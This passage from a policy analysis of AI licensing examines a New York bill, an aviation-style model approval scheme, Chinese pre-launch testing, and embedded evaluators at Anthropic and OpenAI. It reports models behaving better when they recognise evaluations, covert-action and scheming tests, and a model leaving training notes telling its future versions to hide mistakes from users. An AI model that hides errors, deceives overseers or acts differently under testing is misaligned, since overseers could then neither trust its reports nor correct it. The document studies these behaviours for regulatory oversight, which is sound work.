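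The law must also settle what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Under the New York bill, as under section 556, the secretary can refuse a licence only on finding the applicant unfit. Under a newer Banking Law provision for buy-now-pay-later lenders, the superintendent must instead find the applicant fit before issuing one. This provision keeps "financial responsibility" and adds capital requirements that reflect the lender's risks and complexity (New York State Senate, *Conditions precedent to issuing a license; procedure where application is denied*, 2025).

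For AI, it seems sensible to divide the burden of proof. Officials who want to call Larkfield's directors dishonest should have to prove it, but Larkfield should have to show that its program is safe, because it has the test results and the officials don't.

### The ethics and risk management board

The bill gives much of the work of assessing the system to a board that the company appoints. Under section 516, the board must have at least five people, none of whom may be a member, officer or director of the company. The sponsors presumably wanted outsiders, but the section doesn't exclude employees. Larkfield could therefore appoint five of its own programmers, whose salaries depend on the directors they are supposed to check. The section also doesn't require anyone on the board to understand software or medicine.

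Each year the board must send the secretary a report on every licensed system. The report covers the past year's failures, the plan for reducing each risk and any conflicts of interest on the board. It must also list all possible uses of the system, "whether likely or unlikely", and the potential harm from each, however improbable. Larkfield's board could make a fair attempt at such a list for a scan reader, but nobody could complete one for a general chatbot, and trying would probably bury the serious dangers among hundreds of fanciful ones.

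The board's reports go to the secretary, and the bill doesn't give the company's managers a chance to approve them first. That is a strength, but the board can't delay a release. The bill gives board members no express right to see source code or test results, and no protection if the company dismisses them for writing something unwelcome. Since the reports are annual, the application may contain nothing from the board except its members' names and addresses.

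A board member who misrepresents the severity of a risk commits a misdemeanour. The bill punishes other false statements only if a person makes them "knowingly", but it omits that word here. Courts usually read some guilty state of mind into a crime, but a radiologist whom Larkfield invites to join might not want to rely on that. Those who join have a reason to exaggerate every danger. The section also leaves unclear whether a company with ten systems needs one board or ten.

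A better rule would require most of the members to have had no job or contract with the company, and no shares in it, for the previous two years. They would have access to the tests and could warn the agency at once about an urgent danger. The company could still remove a member, but would have to tell the agency why.

### A full approval sequence for a model

*Certified Safe* starts from the model and pays little attention to the character of the company. Its scheme resembles the one the Federal Aviation Administration uses to certify new types of aircraft, and it imagines a new agency, perhaps within the US Department of Energy. In the terms used here it is a product approval, although it starts before the product exists. There are five phases, and the developer needs the agency's approval at the end of each:

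1. The developer discusses its plans with officials and reports how much computing power it expects to use. A model that needs no more than 10^26 operations normally leaves the process here, but officials can keep one with an unusual design.
2. Before training, the developer describes the model's architecture, data and planned uses, and predicts what it will be able to do at several points during training. It must also show that its safety measures and data centres are adequate. A board of independent experts and officials checks all this and authorises the training.
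3. During training, officials compare the model's abilities with the predictions. They also write a list of requirements for release, called the certification basis, while the developer plans an experiment for each requirement.
4. After training, the developer runs the experiments and submits its case. Officials get full access to the model, repeat a sample of the experiments, and may keep the developer from knowing which ones. If the model passes, they issue a card that sets out where and how the developer may use it.
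5. After release, the developer retests the model as new ways of using it appear and reports any incidents. Officials inspect the company and can withdraw approval.

A developer that overestimates its model's capabilities when making its second-phase predictions pays for security it doesn't need, while one that underestimates them risks an interruption. For example, officials could order a pause if the model already matched the best in the world a third of the way through training. Training usually takes months, and planning the tests during that time also reduces the delay before release.

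The scheme emphasises protecting the weights, because anyone who steals a copy has the model. Each data centre's security level would depend on the attackers it could stop. A centre that could stop ordinary criminals but not a foreign intelligence service couldn't be used to train the most capable models. The rules would also cover every place that stores the weights and every employee's access to them.

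In the fourth phase, the developer may have to submit a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument often takes the form of a tree, with a general claim at the top, narrower claims below it, and evidence at the bottom. Larkfield might claim that its program won't lead hospitals to withhold urgent treatment. To support that, it would have to show that the program misses few tumours, works on scans from machines that are new to it, and warns a doctor when an image is too poor to read. An official who doubts the argument can identify which claim lacks evidence.

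Incident reporting would include near misses. If a doctor notices at the last moment that the program has confused two patients, nobody is harmed, but officials learn from the report about a fault that could kill someone in another hospital. When it applies, a company can show only that it has a reporting procedure and has used it honestly for earlier products.

The weakest part of the proposal is the list of requirements, which *Certified Safe* leaves for others to write. Aviation rules can be exact. For example, an airliner's emergency lights must stay bright enough for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing, which a laboratory can measure. Nobody has an equally exact measure of whether a chatbot will help someone attack a power station. *Certified Safe* recommends broader principles at first and more specific rules as regulators gain experience, which is reasonable but leaves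 the first applicants with a lot of uncertainty. Officials must also make sure that an applicant doesn't invent results or release a different model from the one tested.

Anthropic's figures weaken two other assumptions. Most of its 2026 models could have left the process at the first approval. *Certified Safe* also proposes predicting a model's abilities partly from laws that relate computing power to loss, but these predictions will probably be poor when developers do much of their work after pretraining. Comparing the forecast with the model's actual performance in the third phase therefore matters more than the forecast itself.

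*Certified Safe* concludes that state-by-state approval is unlikely to be effective and the scheme needs federal legislation. It seems right about the full sequence, because several states couldn't sensibly supervise the same training run with different tests. But New York could still require a safety case and repeat a sample of the tests before a company operates a model there.

### Reactor operators and Chinese chatbots

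US nuclear regulators examine both the company and the plant. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can require information about an applicant's character and its technical and financial qualifications. The applicant must also supply technical details of the plant, so that the commission can decide whether the public will be adequately protected. Under the commission's long-standing rules, an applicant that isn't a regulated utility must estimate its operating costs for the first five years and show how it will pay them. It must also provide for dismantling the reactor and carry insurance against accidents. The people at the controls need their own licences, for which they take a written examination and an operating test.

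The financial rules are the easiest to copy. When money runs short, a reactor company may postpone maintenance, and an AI company may cut testing or security. The technical rules are harder, because engineers know far more about how reactors fail than about how AI models do.

China has gone further than the United States in testing AI services before they reach the public. Since 2023, companies have had to file public-facing models with regulators before launch, according to Qian's *China's AI Landscape*. Officials call this filing, but it works more like product approval than registration, because a company can't properly launch without completing it. An app that only uses a model already on file goes through a lighter registration with a local office.

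The test procedure comes from a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The company does much of the testing itself. The standard's 2024 predecessor, reproduced in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, applies to service providers that carry out safety assessments, and covers the training data as well as the model. An earlier draft listed 31 risks in five categories and would have barred any source of training data if more than 5% of its content was illegal or inappropriate, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*.

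According to a summary by Tech Jack Solutions, the current standard requires a company to keep at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 legitimate ones. The company tries 300 questions from each set. The model must refuse at least 285 (95%) of the 300 it should refuse, and no more than 15 (5%) of the 300 legitimate ones. The second limit prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything.

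A model whose overall rate is below the pass mark can still pass by chance. One that correctly refused only 93% of such questions in general would have about a one in ten chance of passing on a random sample of 300. A company that could keep drawing new samples would probably pass before long, so officials have good reason to choose the questions or repeat the test.

According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing in China by 31 October 2026, and local offices had registered 955 applications. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) put the totals at 748 and 435 at the end of 2025. Regulators therefore completed nearly 500 filings in ten months, or about 50 a month. A pre-launch test need not bring an industry to a halt, though the counts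 don't show how carefully officials checked each service.

They also don't show that the services are safe in the sense Matheny or Altman meant. Qian explains that the Chinese system exists to monitor AI's effect on public discourse and social stability, and doesn't cover companies' internal use of models. A chatbot could refuse every banned political question and still be good at breaking into computers. Larkfield's scan reader would probably fall outside the system too, because hospitals, not the public, use it.

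Updates are another weakness. Qian found that the records generally cover families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry although they are different models. CSET questions how far officials can enforce the standard's stricter measures, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they revise their models. A licensing law should therefore tie each test result to an exact version of the model.

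### A model eligibility clause

The clause would give the agency a fixed time to decide, perhaps 120 days from a complete application. The agency would have to license any applicant that files satisfactory evidence on each condition in the table, unless it finds specific misconduct that makes the company or its managers unfit. The company would file the first five items once and update them when they changed. It would file the last two for every high-risk system, including those that would need a supplemental licence under the New York bill.

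| Condition | Evidence the applicant would file |
|---|---|
| Honest and competent management | Names of directors, officers and anyone who owns 10% or more; their fraud convictions, revoked licences and false reports to regulators; the qualifications of the staff responsible for safety |
| Enough money to operate safely and compensate victims | Audited accounts, a budget for testing and security, and proof of insurance or a bond |
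| An independent risk board | Members' names, qualifications and financial ties to the company; written rights to see test results and contact the agency |
| Protection of weights and sensitive data | An outside security assessment, a list of storage sites and the rules for staff access |
| Incident reporting | A written procedure, the name of the person responsible, and a record of past incidents and near misses |
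| Tests before deployment | All results, including failures; the test methods; a code that identifies the exact version; access for officials to repeat a sample |
| A written safety case | The intended use, the main ways it could hurt people, the evidence on each, and the conditions under which the company would stop the system |

The 10% figure for owners comes from New York's rules on student loan servicers, where Public.Law's *N.Y. Banking Law Section 713* uses it to define a substantial stockholder. It would be more practical than section 556's "all the stockholders", which would include everyone with a few shares in a listed company. Anyone wanting to acquire 10% of a licensed company would need to notify the agency first.

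The evidence an applicant must provide should depend on how dangerous its system is. Larkfield would test its program on scans from several hospitals and insure itself against claims for misdiagnosis. A frontier developer would test for dangerous capabilities such as hacking, and would need much stronger protection against theft. It would also need a company licence and an approved security plan before training. It would then file the test results and safety case before using the finished model internally.

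Requiring insurance could cause trouble because insurers may have too little experience of AI accidents to set a price. If none would cover Larkfield, they would in effect have refused it a licence. The agency should be able to accept a bond or a cash reserve instead, in an amount that reflects the harm the system could do. No realistic sum would cover the worst accidents people fear from frontier models, so for their developers the tests and the security plan matter far more.

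The agency should also be able to approve an application with conditions. New York already does this for money transmitters. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. Banking Law Section 642*, the superintendent can give written conditional approval, and the applicant then completes the remaining steps. If Larkfield's program worked well on adults but the company had tested it on only forty children, the agency could license it for adults and require a larger trial before any children's hospital used it.

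## Government evaluation during the life of the licence

Two years after getting its licence, Larkfield may have retrained its program several times, and hospitals may be using the program on kinds of patients it was never tested on. The evidence in the application will be out of date. The New York licensing bill therefore gives the Secretary of State continuing powers over every company that holds a licence. The powers are wide, but the bill rarely sets how often officials must use them. It also directs much of their attention to source code, which is poor evidence of how a trained model behaves.

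### Supervision under the New York bill

Section 517, in the text from the New York State Assembly, requires the secretary to periodically review the source code and "outcomes" of each high-risk system. The secretary chooses the dates after considering the system's risk and complexity, how often the company changes it, and whether the company has broken the rules before. The section sets no minimum frequency, so a secretary with few staff could review Larkfield once in ten years without clearly breaching it.

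After a review, the secretary can issue "binding recommendations", which are effectively orders. Larkfield would discuss with the secretary what is feasible, then file a detailed plan and timetable that it must follow. Suppose officials find that the program misses tumours on scans from one make of machine. Larkfield promises to retrain it within four months, but the hospital that had agreed to supply the scans withdraws. Larkfield can then propose a new timetable, and the secretary has thirty days to accept or reject it. If the secretary rejects it, the old timetable still applies.

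This gives engineers time to diagnose a fault before anyone knows how long the repair will take. It is too slow for an urgent danger because the section sets no deadline for the first plan. In an emergency, the secretary would have to suspend the licence instead.

Officials also receive information between reviews:

- The ethics and risk management board files its annual report, which must also consider whether the company should restrict some uses and whether it could enforce the restrictions.
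- The company files its own annual report on its business, under penalty of perjury, and any special reports that the secretary requests.
- The company must notify the department of a malfunction that harmed someone or lasted long enough to do so.
- The system generates a log every time it runs, and the company keeps the logs for ten years.

The company must also keep a backup of every version. This is one of the most useful provisions in the bill for investigators, because if a patient dies, officials could run the version the hospital was using that day on the same scan.

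Ten years is a sensible period for keeping medical logs, since a missed tumour may not come to light for a long time, but it creates a large and sensitive archive. If forty hospitals each put 300 scans a day through Larkfield's program, the company would hold about 44 million entries after ten years. The bill leaves it to the secretary to make rules on what the logs contain, how they are encrypted and who can access them. Those rules could require companies to keep the version number and the recommendation for the full ten years, but to delete scans and chatbot conversations much sooner unless someone has reported an incident.

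Under section 526, the secretary can examine a licensee's accounts, source code and logs whenever necessary, and the licensee pays. The resulting reports are confidential unless the secretary decides that publication would serve justice and the public.

The licence has no fixed term, so none of this has to happen by a set date. Under sections 511, 513 and 515, the licence stays in force until the secretary suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up. Yet section 507 provides for renewal fees, and section 515 lists grounds on which a licence "may not be renewed". The sponsors probably intended a renewal system and left out the date, or borrowed the words from a statute that had one.

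A three-year term, for example, would guarantee at least one full review every three years and make the company update its evidence. The usual objection is that a backlog could close a company that has done nothing wrong. New York's general law on administrative procedure already addresses this by keeping an existing licence in force while officials consider a timely renewal application.

### What source code can't show

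In a conventional program, a programmer has written each rule, and an expert who reads the code can often find the line that causes an error. The source code of a neural network mostly specifies how to multiply an input by a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and the model's behaviour depends on them, but nobody can yet read them as a programmer reads code. If Larkfield trained the same code once on adults' scans and once on children's, it would get two programs with identical source code that make different mistakes.

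Officials should still inspect the code, which shows whether the logs record what they should, who can access the weights, and whether the shutdown control required by section 525 is connected to the system. The training code is more informative because it shows which behaviour the developer rewarded. If an official found that Larkfield had penalised false alarms ten times as heavily as missed tumours, they would know to test first for missed tumours.

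"Outcomes" is the more useful word in section 517, though the bill doesn't define it. For a general-purpose model, officials would first need tests of capabilities and safeguards. A capability test measures what dangerous help a skilled, determined person can get from the model, and a safeguard test measures how reliably the developer's protections stop that person. In August 2025 OpenAI published results from a joint exercise in which it and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI tested whether the models could be talked out of their rules, whether they invented facts, which instructions they followed when a user contradicted the developer, and whether they engaged in scheming, which means pretending to share the developer's aims while pursuing others.

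Officials would then compare the company's incident reports with its logs to find unreported incidents, which can be numerous. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November 2026, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The agency would also need to inspect security separately, including by hiring people to try to steal the weights.

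Company conduct is the hardest part to judge from outside. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, most outside evaluators have tested models through external interfaces before release, although much of the risk depends on how developers use and control models internally. The paper recommends starting with how the company monitors its own AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned with their developers' aims.

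A review of a company's conduct can assess whether it applies its own thresholds honestly, which tests of the finished models would not. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, checked part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report against private company data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

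### Models that recognise a test

AI models can behave better when they recognise that they are being evaluated. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes tests that the company built with Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI. The tests measured how often a model took covert actions, meaning that it deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to its task. After special training, the rate in OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. But OpenAI warned that models were also getting better at recognising evaluations, so some of the improvement may have come from models behaving well because they recognised the test.

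Officials can make tests more realistic and keep them secret, and both help for a while. Records of ordinary use are better evidence because they come from real work and contain far more examples. If a model hides an error once in every 10,000 tasks, a test of 500 tasks has about a 5% chance of including a hidden error. A sample of 50,000 logged tasks has a better than 99% chance, though someone still has to notice the error.

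Training records matter for the same reason. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found one of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide mistakes from users. Questioning the finished model might never have revealed this. The New York bill lets the secretary demand "all relevant" documents and logs in an investigation, which should cover training records. But section 524 requires logs only when a licensee's system operates, so the secretary's rules would need to cover training explicitly.

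### Approval of changes

Section 519 sorts changes to a licensed system into four kinds:

| Change | Definition | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Update | Minor improvements, corrections and "any other change" meant to increase functionality, compatibility, security or performance | None |
| Modification | Alters how the system makes decisions | 30 business days, extendable by up to 30 more |
| Upgrade | Adds features or functions | Same as for a modification |
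| Rewrite | In effect creates a new version, or undoes much of what the secretary found in the original application | 180 business days, extendable by up to 180 days |

The definitions of "modification" and "update" overlap badly. If Larkfield changes its code so that the program finds smaller tumours, the change is a modification because it alters how the program makes decisions, and an update because it is meant to increase performance. The definition of an update also includes the word "modifications". Larkfield could treat the change as an update and release the new version that afternoon, while a more cautious competitor with the same improvement treated it as a modification and waited for months. A court might confine updates to minor changes, since most of the definition is about those, but the phrase "any other change" supports a broader reading.

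Other sections add to the confusion. Section 519 exempts updates from approval, but section 510 extends the registration duty to them, and section 517 lets the secretary make binding recommendations about update procedures.

A worse gap is that all four definitions refer to changes in source code. When Larkfield retrains its program on new scans, it changes the weights and may not touch the code, so the most important kind of change could escape review. Courts could close the gap by treating weights as source code, but hosting platforms would then count as operators. The legislature should define a change by its effect on the system's behaviour, whether the developer altered the code, the weights or the instructions it gives the model.

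One benefit of the exemption is that a company can fix a security flaw at once, without leaving attackers several weeks to exploit it.

#### How long approval takes

At five business days a week, the secretary has six weeks to decide on a modification or upgrade, or twelve with the extension. A decision on a rewrite can take up to 36 weeks. The extension for a rewrite is 180 "days" rather than business days, so it adds almost 26 weeks, for a total of about 62. Public holidays would add a little more.

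If the secretary misses the deadline for deciding on a modification or upgrade, the company automatically gets approval. That protects companies from a slow office, but dangerous changes can get through if the office has too few staff to review them in time. The bill doesn't make clear whether the same rule applies to rewrites.

Developers of the most capable models work much faster than these deadlines. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026, or roughly one every six weeks. The company releases models less often than it trains them, but still much more often than once every 62 weeks. Crosman's (2026) *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order* shows that its Fable 5 model was already public by mid-June. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards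 Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, dates the safety documentation for Opus 5.5 to about the end of September, some fifteen weeks later.

A newly trained model would probably count as a rewrite, unless the secretary treated it as a separate system that needs a supplemental licence. At its recent rate, Anthropic could finish about ten more models while waiting the full 62 weeks for a decision on one. Internal models might have to wait too, because section 519 bars the company from putting an unapproved change into a version available "for private use".

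If a new model is dangerous, New Yorkers are better off without it, and officials need time to find out. But waiting makes people safer only when officials use the time for testing. Time in a queue leaves hospitals and businesses with an older model whose faults may be well known. Recent outside reviews of AI companies have taken from six weeks to four months, so a limit of about sixteen weeks for a major new model would give officials enough time for serious testing, especially if they began during training, as *Certified Safe* proposes.

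#### Agreeing on changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration has a better method for routine changes to medical software. Since 2022, the law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and how they will affect patients. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Changes outside the plan need the usual review.

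Larkfield could propose to retrain its program whenever it obtains scans from a new make of machine. It would test each new version on 5,000 scans not used in training, and release the version only if it missed no more tumours than the last one among men, among women and in each age group. Officials would see the results but wouldn't have to approve each release. If Larkfield wanted the program to recommend drug doses, it would have to apply for approval.

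This kind of plan works because Larkfield knows what it wants the program to do better and can measure the improvement. Developers of general-purpose models often don't know which abilities a round of training will add, but they could still agree in advance on a set of tests and limits. For example, a new version that stayed within the limits on hacking and biological weapons could go ahead after a short notice period, and any other version would need a full review. Because a model may detect the tests and behave differently during them, officials would also have to check a sample of real use after release.

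### Examiners who visit and examiners who stay

Bank supervision is one precedent for deciding how often to inspect a licensed business. Federal law requires examiners to conduct a full on-site examination of most insured banks at least once every twelve months, though well-run banks with less than $3 billion in assets can go eighteen months. The examiners look at a bank's capital, the quality of its loans, its management, its earnings, whether it could meet sudden withdrawals, and how a change in interest rates would affect it, and then give it a confidential rating. At the largest banks, teams of examiners work on site throughout the year.

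The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has placed resident inspectors at reactors since the late 1970s, traditionally at least two at each site. They can walk into most parts of the plant without an escort, read its records and watch the operators at work. The commission limits how long an inspector stays at one plant, so that inspectors don't adopt the staff's view of its problems.

Neither arrangement works unless somebody acts on the findings. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had been too slow to make the bank fix its problems. An AI agency could likewise write many accurate reports on Larkfield without getting the program changed.

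A fixed cycle like the one for banks would be enough for Larkfield, with an examination every twelve months at first and every eighteen after two clean ones. A frontier developer changes too quickly for that schedule. If it trains a new model every six weeks, examiners who visit once a year would miss most of them, and it may do its riskiest work before it releases anything to the public. Such a company needs resident examiners. No government has placed examiners in a frontier developer, but in the autumn of 2026 two companies began to admit outsiders.

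### The outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and cited bank supervisors as a precedent. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. The negotiations that followed were mostly about publication. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic's position softened within days. Anthropic disputed that this described all its talks, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve whole reports.

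Ten days later Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what they publish about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require them to remove information in narrow categories it defined beforehand, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

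Some evaluators at Anthropic have different terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic is also developing an intermediate level, at which evaluators would get more information than SecureBio does and could publish without approval, subject to redactions.

OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms are narrower. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes many of the terms, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out one assessor's agreement in detail.

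| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, privileged documents or model architecture; narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; agreed models and periods; staff whom OpenAI selects; redactions |
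| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal; a second study still under discussion |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; a handful of models; no publication about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

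The rule on internal models seriously restricts what the public can learn. Transluce will study at least one such model, and its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public will read only about models already on sale. A state agency would most want the findings on unreleased models, because it could still stop their release.

Access to employees is almost as important. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to speak to staff, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee outside the approved group approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what an employee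 tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. These rules would give an engineer who wanted to report a hidden accident good reason to stay silent.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can also withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons. Apollo's terms, however, rule out redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Companies can fairly ask for some delay before publication, since a report that described an open security hole would help attackers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, lists time to fix problems before publication among OpenAI's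 principles.

#### Redaction and independence

An earlier METR project at Anthropic shows that redaction can make an evaluation harder to check even when relations are good. METR staff spent eleven weeks there studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would show competitors how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

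McCandlish's reason justifies keeping some details from the public, but not from a regulator. A state examiner with a subpoena could see everything METR saw, as well as the model architecture. Under section 526 of the New York bill, however, the examiner's report would stay confidential unless the secretary chose to release it. New Yorkers could therefore learn less from their own government's examination than from METR's redacted report. The bill should require the agency to publish its conclusions on each frontier developer and describe anything important it leaves out.

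The voluntary arrangements also depend on the companies' goodwill. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, because METR has too few staff, its authority lasts only as long as Anthropic permits, and some of its people have close social ties to AI companies. METR itself has disclosed those ties. The criticism about authority seems right, since METR cannot compel an answer or delay a release, and a company can end the arrangement if a report embarrasses it.

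A new state agency would have the authority but little of the expertise, and many of the people with that expertise work at organisations like METR, so the agency could appoint outside assessors itself. It would choose them from an approved list, set the scope, charge the company for the work and receive the full report. METR took no payment for its eleven-week project at Anthropic, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI, but a system covering hundreds of companies can't rely on unpaid work. Assessors would have to disclose personal ties and wait a year or two before taking a job at a company they had examined.

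### Staff and fees

No official estimate exists of how many examiners New York would need, so the figures here are assumptions. Suppose the state licenses 200 high-risk systems, four examiners spend six weeks on each system every year, and an examiner works 46 weeks a year and costs $200,000, including benefits and office costs. The reviews would take 4,800 person-weeks a year (200 × 4 × 6). At 46 weeks per examiner, the state would need about 104 examiners, who would cost about $20.9 million a year, or $104,000 per system.

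Each system would get 24 person-weeks. METR's project at Anthropic used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is 27 or 28 person-weeks on one question about one company. Apollo's six people will spend about 104 person-weeks on OpenAI. So 24 would be low for a frontier model and probably more than Larkfield's scan reader needs.

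With the same total, the agency could give each of ten frontier systems a review as large as Apollo's and have almost 20 person-weeks left for each of the other 190.

Software may save some of this labour, but the agency shouldn't count on it yet. After the Hugging Face break-in, three outside researchers had six days in all at OpenAI's offices, with so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work often missed key details, was wrong or was hard to understand, Mother Jones reports.

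Approvals under section 519 would require even more staff. If each company sought approval for four modifications a year, and each modification took one examiner two weeks, the agency would need another 35 people. Without them, it would miss its deadlines and the changes would take effect unexamined. Agreeing on change plans in advance would save more of this work than any other reform discussed here.

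The salary assumption may be too low, because the agency would compete for staff with AI companies and well-funded nonprofits. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, more than three times the annual cost of the examination staff in this example. If each examiner cost $400,000, the cost per system would double.

Section 507 requires total fees from companies to cover at least the full cost of running the system. The department must set each fee according to the cost of enforcement, the size of the business and the risk it poses, so fees need not be equal. A flat fee of $104,000 would take about 5% of Larkfield's revenue if that revenue were $2 million. If the fee were instead $20,000 for each of the 190 ordinary systems, it would have to be about $1.7 million for each of the ten frontier systems, which is about a third of 1% of revenue for a developer with revenue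 of $500 million.

Section 526 separately requires each licensee to pay for its own examinations. The department would have to subtract those payments when it set the general fees, or it would recover the same costs twice. An agency that depends on a few large companies for most of its income may also hesitate to revoke their licences. Fixing the fee schedule for several years and sending the money to the state treasury would reduce this risk.

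Even then, the fees wouldn't guarantee that the department could hire any examiners. Section 507's heading refers to the "disposition" of the fees, but the section doesn't create a fund for them, and section 502 lets the department hire only within the limits of its appropriation. If the legislature passed the bill and then appropriated money for ten examiners, each would have about 20 systems to evaluate, which leaves less than two and a half person-weeks a year for each system.

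## Suspension, appeal and the legal limits on a state licence

Suppose an examiner finds that the newest version of Larkfield's scan reader misses tumours on scans from one make of machine, and that the company knew and told nobody. The New York licensing bill gives the Secretary of State several ways to stop the program, some without a hearing. Courts would probably uphold most of these powers against a company that sells a scan reader. They would be stricter if the company ran a chatbot or published code, because the licence would come closer to controlling speech.

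### Grounds and emergency powers

Section 515, in the text from the New York State Assembly, lists five grounds for suspending or revoking a licence:

- the company has not met its reporting requirements;
- it has broken any provision of the bill;
- it knowingly let another firm's uncertified system connect to its own;
- a fact exists that clearly would have justified refusing the licence in the first place;
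- it has not paid money that the secretary lawfully demanded, or has not complied with the secretary's demands, rulings or requirements.

The section doesn't reserve revocation for serious cases. Larkfield's silence about the tumours falls under the first two grounds, but so does an annual report filed a day late. After a revocation, the secretary can issue a new licence once there is no longer a clear reason to refuse one.

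The department must normally give notice and a chance to be heard before it takes a licence away. There are three exceptions:

| Power | When officials can use it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Short suspension (section 515) | "Good cause", a substantial risk of public harm, or a substantial risk that code will spread beyond control | 30 days |
| Summary suspension (section 502) | A written finding that public health, safety or welfare requires emergency action | None, but proceedings must begin and end "promptly" |
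| Immediate revocation, cancellation or suspension (section 502) | A violation, where immediate action is necessary to protect the public | None |

The wording on summary suspension matches New York's general law on administrative procedure, so the state's courts already know how to apply it. Immediate revocation is harder to justify, because a suspension would protect patients just as quickly without permanently taking the licence before the company has answered. "Good cause" is too broad a standard for a power used without a hearing, since it might cover an unpaid fee. The thirty-day limit is also weak, because nothing in the bill stops the secretary from ordering a second short suspension or switching to summary suspension on the thirty-first day.

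With annual revenue of $2 million, Larkfield would lose about $164,000 in a thirty-day shutdown. If forty hospitals each put 300 scans a day through the program, doctors would have to read 360,000 scans without it, and would probably miss some tumours that it would have found. The fault in this example affects only one make of machine, so an order to stop using the program on scans from those machines would protect the same patients and do much less harm. Section 502 also lets the department take "any other action necessary", which is probably wide enough to allow such an order. The bill should require officials to consider one before they shut a whole system down.

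### Hearings, appeals and due process

Under the Fourteenth Amendment, a state can't take property without due process of law. A licence counts as property for this purpose if the state can withdraw it only on stated grounds. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) applies the Supreme Court's usual due process test to AI licences. A court weighs how much the licence matters to its holder, how likely the procedure is to produce a mistake that a better one would prevent, and how much the better procedure would burden the government.

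Mark and Scher's closest precedent is *Bell v. Burson* (1971). Georgia suspended the licence of any uninsured driver who had an accident and didn't post security for the damage, regardless of fault. The Supreme Court held that the state first had to hold a hearing on whether the driver might reasonably be liable. In an emergency the government can act before a hearing, as when it seizes diseased food, and Mark and Scher expect courts to extend this exception to a dangerous AI model.

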